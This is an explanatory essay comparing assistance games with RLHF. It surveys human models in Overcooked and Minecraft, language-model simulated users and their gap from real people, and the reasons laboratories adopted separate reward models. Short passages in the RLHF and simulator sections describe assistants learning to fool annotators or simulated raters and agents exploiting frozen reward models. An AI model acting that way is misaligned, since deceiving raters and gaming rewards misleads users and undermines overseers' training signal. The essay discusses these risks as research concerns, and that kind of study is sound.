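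Self-trained agents failed with humans in ordinary ways. In a kitchen with two pots, an agent used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept bumping into the human until she gave way.

A model fitted to real people can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two and fitted a separate human model to each half. A planner that relied on one model but played with the other got stuck in loops and could do much worse than with the right model. PPO was less affected by the same mismatch, perhaps because its training partner acted partly at random. The benefit for real players was also smaller in the two kitchens where the imitation model was poor.

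The partner may also want something the designers left out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked agent trained with partners who played in many different ways, but all for the game's score. The paper then pairs the agent with someone who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The agent, which never trained with a partner who had this preference, still adds onions and produces worthless mixed soups.

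### People adapt to their assistants

A best response assumes that the human's policy stays fixed, but people change how they act once they know their assistant. The designers need a human model to train the assistant, and they need the trained assistant to find out how people will behave with it. They can start with an approximate model, train an assistant, record people using it, refit the model and train again. Carroll and colleagues suggest this kind of repeated data collection. It resembles collecting fresh batches of comparisons in RLHF, except that people must play whole games with the new assistant in each round. The process also may not settle, or may settle on a poor way of working together.

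People can make a bad assistant look better by adapting to it. Real Overcooked players learned that a self-trained agent always carried soup by the same route, so they got out of its way. The imitation model could not learn this, which may explain why self-trained agents did less badly with people than in simulation. Because the imitation model is fixed, an assistant trained with it also gets no practice at using people's ability to adapt.

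In Minecraft, the human models leave out much of this. piKL plans the person's next moves as if the other player will do nothing. That may be why the cross-entropy of its best version rises from 1.98 for people playing alone to 2.20 for people with an assistant, about twice the rise for the imitation model it is built on. The recorded assistant was also a human, so the data could not show how people adapt to a machine. The 16-person study suggests that this gap did not matter much for building a visible house, but it might matter more in conversation, where users can learn to phrase requests for a particular assistant.

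Another response is to train the agent with many kinds of partner instead of predicting one. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested such an agent with 25 people in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, because people adapt too unpredictably for a simulation to show how well it would work with them. It was the only one of four agents to score higher than people did with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Training with varied partners protects the agent against an unexpected convention, but as the tomato example shows, designers still have to think of the right kinds of variety.

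### Behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

Better data would improve predictions of what people do, but even perfect predictions would not reveal what people want, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and many pairs give the same policy.

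Suppose a cook always makes soup. She may want soup and be good at getting it. She may hate soup but always pick the option she likes least. Or she may want nothing and make soup out of habit. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every kitchen, so watching her for longer does not help to tell them apart. More generally, for any reward function, there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

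Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and find that the silly explanations are among the simplest. The explanation that she acts by habit and wants nothing needs little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic account also has to describe her goals and her biases separately. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the perverse cook is about as simple as the competent one. This part of the argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and nobody knows how to define "reasonable" precisely.

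Designers therefore have to add assumptions, such as Boltzmann rationality, about how people's goals relate to their actions. There is some hope of finding good ones, because people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. The Minecraft team had an easier problem because they gave each player a plan to build. They knew θ for every recorded game, so they could fit a model of how people act on a known goal. Nobody can look up the true goal behind an ordinary conversation in the same way.

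### What RLHF assumes instead

With two options and η = 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley-Terry rule used to fit reward models. RLHF therefore also relies on a model of the human, and the same ambiguity applies to it. The predicted choices would be the same if every score changed sign and labellers tended to choose what they liked less. Developers rule this out by assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer, a reasonable assumption that does not come from the data.

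Random mistakes do little harm to this model. They shrink the gaps between scores but leave the better reply ahead, whereas systematic mistakes can reverse the order. If 60 per cent of labellers pick a wrong answer because it sounds confident, the fitted model scores it about 0.4 points above the right one, and more such labels only make that estimate more precise. *AssistanceZero* criticises RLHF on these grounds, arguing that if annotators can be fooled, training rewards an assistant for fooling them.

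In an assistance game, the assistant gains no reward by fooling the simulated person, because the reward depends on her actual goal. This protection depends on how accurately the simulation represents real people. After training, the assistant can judge a real user's goal only from what she does. If she accepts a faulty answer because she missed the fault, and the simulated person never missed faults, the assistant will infer that she wanted that answer.

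RLHF does not need to predict what people do next, but only because it usually scores a single reply and nothing after it. This in effect assumes that the user's reaction does not matter, which may be nearly true for a factual question but not for a vague request to write an article.

A joint policy's model of the human also takes more work to check than a reward model. Designers can use held-out comparisons to test how well a reward model fits. For a joint policy, they have to train an assistant and then watch people use it, because a model of the human can predict old recordings well and still not be good enough, as happened with the imitation models in Minecraft. RLHF assumes less about people, but its assumptions can still be wrong.

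### Language models as simulated users

For chat assistants, a language model could simulate the user, as *AssistanceZero* proposes, perhaps after fine-tuning on real conversations. It would already have learned from a lot of human writing, so it could start without the recordings that Minecraft required.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained assistants in much this way. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a goal $g$. To score a reply $m$ after a conversation $h$, the program simulated the next few turns and averaged the results:

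$$\text{score}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big]$$

Here $f$ is a simulated continuation, and $R^*$ combines task success, a language model's rating of the interaction and a penalty for length. A clarifying question can score highly if it leads to a better result later.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on writing, programming and mathematics. With simulated users, the best version solved 16.5 per cent of a set of difficult mathematics problems, up from 11.0 per cent before training. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and time spent fell by 10.4 per cent. Training an assistant with a role-playing model can therefore help real users.

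*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports a less encouraging result for role-play. It changed only the simulated user, keeping the starting assistant, the judges and the training algorithm the same. Three simulated users were prompted to role-play, and the fourth was fine-tuned on what real people had typed in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The table shows how many items each assistant satisfied on checklists for real requests, and its score out of 100 with two of the simulated users.

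| User in training | Checklist items satisfied | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting assistant) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| basic role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| role-player, real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| role-player with a personality | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

All four trained assistants look equally good with the basic role-player. The differences appear only with a user who withholds information and writes unclearly, and they grow as the conversation gets longer. A developer who tested an assistant only on the simulator it was trained with would miss them.

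The same pattern held for 283 real people on writing tasks. They preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-player to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1 per cent of the time. Using a larger model for the simulated user brought a significant gain only when that model was fine-tuned. It is unclear why Wu and colleagues found a benefit from role-play and this study did not. The two studies used different assistants, rewards and instructions for the simulated user, and any of these could explain the difference.

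### How far simulated users are from real ones

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* reported that direct comparisons of simulated and real users in interactive settings were still scarce. Two larger comparisons followed within months, both using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. On their 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated users were too polite and too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people, and 1 per cent of its turns were short, compared with 29 per cent for people. The agent succeeded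 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent of the time with simulated users.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the simulator by telling it how people behave, using GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Average results can also hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of 50. The average with people in the United States was close, at 45.2 per cent, but the rates differed more at particular levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On those where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, its success rate with people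 was 39.0 per cent.

The simulation was also much less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time with real speakers of African American Vernacular English and 50.6 per cent with real speakers of Standard American English. An assistant trained with such a simulator might serve some users better than others without this showing during training, although Seshadri and colleagues studied only evaluation and did not train assistants.

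Fine-tuning produced the best training partner for open-ended chat, but the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, below most general models. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was also trained on data from WildChat users. The type of task probably explains the different results. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about an order or a flight, and these small models often failed to, sometimes even introducing themselves as the customer service agent. A simulator that suits one kind of assistant may be useless for another, so developers would need human data from each setting.

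Unlike the Minecraft recordings, WildChat does not include its users' goals. A language model's summary of each conversation serves as θ instead, and any mistake in the summary becomes part of the goal the assistant learns to help achieve.

The fine-tuned user also has the circularity problem, because it learned from people who were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and people may react differently to a newer assistant. As a partial check, the researchers fitted another simulated user to later conversations with other assistants. The assistant trained with the original fine-tuned user still scored highest with this new one, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. The researchers still warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant, and they suggest retraining it or simulating only a few turns from points in real conversations.

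Newer simulators also rate the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated user to write the user's messages and evaluate the assistant from the user's point of view after every turn. Turn-by-turn ratings could give a clearer training signal than a single score at the end. But if those ratings became the reward, an assistant could again gain by fooling the user. The separate judge in the *AssistanceZero* proposal was meant to prevent this.

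## What is known about why laboratories chose the separate pipeline

No laboratory seems to have published an account of choosing between RLHF and an assistance game for its chat assistant. The public evidence is mainly two research papers that predate such assistants, later recollections by people who built RLHF, and the opinions of researchers who worked on assistance games. Most of it suggests that the separate pipeline was easier to get working, but the builders also wanted the separation for reasons largely unrelated to difficulty.

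### What the builders wrote in 2017 and 2018

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind required a method that could handle tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. It also had to let non-experts teach the system, scale to large problems, and use little human feedback. These requirements ruled out imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, which need demonstrations that people can hardly give for a many-jointed robot with a very non-human body. They also ruled out having a person supply every reward, which would take too much human time.

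The paper doesn't argue against assistance games and mentions them only as a wider framework that includes its own method. Assistance games meet some of the same requirements but not others. The exact solvers of the time did not scale, and training an assistant through practice with real people would have taken far too much of their time. But a person can steer an assistant without being able to do the whole job herself. A non-expert could use an assistant designed as a best response to ordinary human behaviour, but not one designed as half of an optimal pair, because the user would have to know the pair's convention.

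Christiano told TIME that the first project used simulated robots and games because deep reinforcement learning was most successful there. He also pointed to earlier work, especially in robotics, on learning reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify. Christiano has recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to still thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. A design that also needed a model of how people behave would presumably have been harder to defend than RLHF.

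Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made a fuller case for the separation. Three of the six authors had also worked on the 2017 paper. They proposed learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it, and listed four advantages:

- The user doesn't have to give feedback on every interaction.
- Developers can tell a fault in the reward model from a fault in the policy.
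- They can plug in a more capable reinforcement learning agent when one appears.
- The user doesn't have to work out which earlier actions led to a good result.

The first and last are advantages over training a policy directly on a user's feedback, and an assistant trained with a simulated person would also have them. The other two are engineering advantages that depend on keeping the reward model separate from the policy. They would remain even if somebody found a fast way to solve assistance games.

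Leike and colleagues also wanted a method that would cost no more and perform no worse than other ways of training, so that developers would have no incentive to build unaligned agents. Reward modelling suited this aim because it could benefit from general progress in supervised and reinforcement learning. Researchers could also start at once, because existing benchmarks came with programmed rewards. An experimenter could hide these rewards from the learner and use them to answer its queries in place of a person. Assistance research had little more than small kitchen and grid-world environments to start from.

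Another reason was that the separate pipeline could be extended to tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Suppose developers are training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user judges the novel with their help. Developers train these helpers by reward modelling too, on simpler tasks. Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modelling. It needs a step in training where somebody evaluates the result, and developers must be able to improve that evaluation without redesigning the policy.

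Christiano had a similar motive. He saw RLHF as a basic version of more elaborate schemes that also learn from expensive evaluations, and thought it should come first. Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still follows this approach. AI systems help people produce an oversight signal, and developers then train the model on it. Ideally, the signal is as good as the judgement of someone who understood all the reasons behind an output. This motive would have favoured a separate evaluation step even if assistance games had been easy to solve.

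### A direct comparison from DeepMind

Leike and colleagues also compare reward modelling with CIRL, the original name for assistance games. Their comparison is the closest thing in the public record to a laboratory's reason for not building assistance games. However, they compare the two as research directions and report no experiment with the two designs.

Their first objection concerns the starting distribution over reward functions. An assistance game requires someone to specify this distribution instead of a reward function, and the assistant's performance depends on how good the distribution is. In the kitchen example, somebody has to decide that the person might want a sandwich or soup. If she wants an omelette, which has zero probability, the robot can't learn this however long it watches her.

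They also call computing the optimal solution "not realistic", because designers cannot prescribe how a user should behave. In an efficient pair of policies, the human might use their first moves to communicate θ in an agreed code, after which both players run ordinary reinforcement learning. But a user who could do that could have given the reward function to an ordinary agent. Real users are usually not aware of all their preferences, and may find it easier to reveal them through choices.

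The second objection is about people and doesn't rely on the hardness theorems. It is convincing against the optimal pair, but weaker against a best response to a model of ordinary behaviour. The designers need that model, but nobody has to tell the user what to do. The objection about the starting distribution applies to both targets, but data can help, as the Minecraft team showed by using houses that people had built. Reward models have a related problem. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model needs suitable built-in tendencies to generalise correctly from limited data. Their comparison therefore gives good reasons not to pursue exact solutions, but much weaker reasons not to pursue approximate training, which nobody had yet shown to work on a large problem.

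They kept two ideas from CIRL: the agent optimises a reward function that it cannot observe, and finding efficient ways to communicate the user's intentions is a central problem. They even hoped that the agent would share responsibility for deciding when it needed feedback, which is part of what an assistance policy does.

Their paper also describes a different pipeline from the one laboratories later used. In it, the reward model and the agent learn at the same time, with the user in the loop, because agents had learned to exploit frozen reward models. A year later, Ziegler and colleagues made the case for freezing the reward model between batches of labels.

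### What assistance researchers concluded

*AssistanceZero* gives the most direct explanation from assistance-game research. It reports that people largely dismissed assistance games in complex settings because of "seemingly insurmountable challenges", namely planning under uncertainty and modelling the human. For the first challenge it cites complexity results from 1987 and 2003, which show that such planning can be hard but are not evidence of what anyone at a laboratory thought. The explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction by researchers who all worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and were advocating a new method meant to overcome both challenges.

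The original proponents were more optimistic about computation. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argued that assistance games are computationally similar to POMDPs and that standard POMDP methods can be adapted into efficient algorithms for them. Hadfield-Menell was more worried about a person and a robot whose strategies don't match. If the person treats her moves purely as a code, the pair can learn as well as possible, but they can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her moves differently. This worry is close to DeepMind's objection about prescribing the user's behaviour.

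The thesis lists OpenAI among its funders, and the 2017 and 2018 papers discuss CIRL, so the laboratories had probably heard of assistance games. This evidence doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI considered building one for a product.

In 2026, Lawrence Chan, who led the work on the assistive bandit, judged such formalisms more harshly. He thinks they were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings and not very fruitful as theory, and that researchers had good reason to largely give up on studying them. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he still considers it important that people often learn what they like only by experiencing it. But it was far from obvious how to build this into a working algorithm, and his own paper avoided the question by using black-box optimisation. He would now replace several of its theorems with a simple test on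 real human data.

If Chan is right about the theory, a faster solver might not have changed much, because developers would still have found little in the theory to use. His verdict is a former participant's opinion, given in a quickly written review, and does not cover what laboratories discussed. Some researchers have also continued to work on assistance games, including Stuart Russell, who worked on both *AssistanceZero* and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

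In Rohin Shah's view, assistance games address what an AI system should do and deep learning addresses how to get it to do that, so he doesn't treat the two designs as direct rivals. He came to see the second problem as more pressing and moved most of his work to it. He has also said that ChatGPT and similar products behave much like assistants, though he doubts that the Berkeley research contributed much to this. On this account, a laboratory could take the behaviour it wanted from one line of work and the training method from the other without rejecting assistance games.

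### Did language models make joint training unnecessary?

A pretrained language model can often work out what a user wants from the prompt alone. Laboratories might therefore have ignored assistance games because these would have added little, even if training had been easy. Leike and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2018, when they suggested that agents that had already learned concepts such as fairness, cooperation and other people's mental states might need much less feedback to learn a user's intentions.

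Pretraining cannot explain the original choice, because the 2017 experiments involved robots and Atari games and used no pretrained language model. It could explain why laboratories didn't reconsider. To test whether pretraining or tractability is the better explanation, researchers could train one copy of a language model with RLHF and another by joint training with realistic simulated users, spend the same computation on both, and test them on vague requests from real people. If joint training needed little computation but brought little benefit, pretraining would be the better explanation.

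No published experiment seems to do exactly this. The closest are the simulated-user studies, in which real people noticed an improvement. So there was still room for improvement, although RLHF might have achieved some of it too. Pretraining probably makes joint training easier, so if difficulty was the main obstacle in 2017, it should be a smaller one now.

### One reply at a time

An integrated policy has little advantage when the task ends after one reply. OpenAI's early work on stories and summaries was like this, with no later turn in which the model could use a user's answer. *AssistanceZero* argues that training for highly rated single replies also discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions or hedging. The choice of product may therefore have favoured RLHF before anyone compared the methods.

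But Anthropic's labellers were already holding whole conversations in 2022, and the group still trained on comparisons between single replies. If the product's format had been decisive, one would expect training to have moved to whole conversations too. Labs may have kept using single replies because they were easier to compare and score, in which case the explanation from product format is partly an explanation from tractability. Records of attempts to score whole conversations would help test this, especially if they showed whether a team stopped because of cost or because users didn't benefit.

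Some developers now train models over hundreds of turns on one programming problem, but in those turns the models interact with software rather than a person. This is weak evidence that the remaining difficulty is modelling the human.

### Staff and tools

There is better evidence that laboratories built on what they already had. Christiano's team picked tasks where deep reinforcement learning worked, and Leike and colleagues counted the fit with existing research as an advantage. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says he believes John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Schulman focused on reinforcement learning, and Christiano expected that he would have produced RLHF or something equally good anyway.

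Hadfield-Menell describes an older habit behind this choice. AI researchers had long specified a goal and left a general-purpose algorithm to find the behaviour, much as a programmer writes source code and leaves the compiler to produce the program. RLHF fits this pattern well because it changes where the goal comes from but still gives it to a general-purpose algorithm, whereas an assistance game has no finished goal to give.

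Yet the same tools could train assistance policies. Chan did this with PPO in 2017, and AlphaZero, which *AssistanceZero* later adapted, appeared the same year. Laboratories therefore had optimisers for both designs but lacked a convincing simulated person. If a laboratory had realistic simulated users and still trained only on scores from a separate reward model, habit would look like a more important reason than difficulty, but laboratories disclose too little about their current training to tell whether this is happening.

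### The people who carried the method

RLHF may also have spread because the people who invented it worked at the laboratories that had the large models. OpenAI and DeepMind staff wrote the 2017 paper. Christiano told TIME that when he left OpenAI in 2021, several of his collaborators were leaving to found Anthropic. Another commenter on his post objected that, before ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline, and Anthropic had many of the same people. He wanted to see RLHF teams elsewhere that did not descend from Christiano's work.

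Meta had a large RLHF pipeline by 2023, which is good evidence that the method was practical to copy. It is weak evidence that Meta would have arrived at RLHF independently, because by then the method had been published and a product built with it was visibly popular. Testing how much particular people influenced the choice would require a laboratory where assistance researchers had as much say as RLHF's inventors did at OpenAI, and there is no obvious example.

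The same discussion suggests that people in the field were comparing RLHF with simpler methods rather than with assistance games, which would have been more complicated. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. His critic replied that RLHF was much more flexible and that good example dialogues would have been hard to produce. Christiano also thought that if developers had not adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well.
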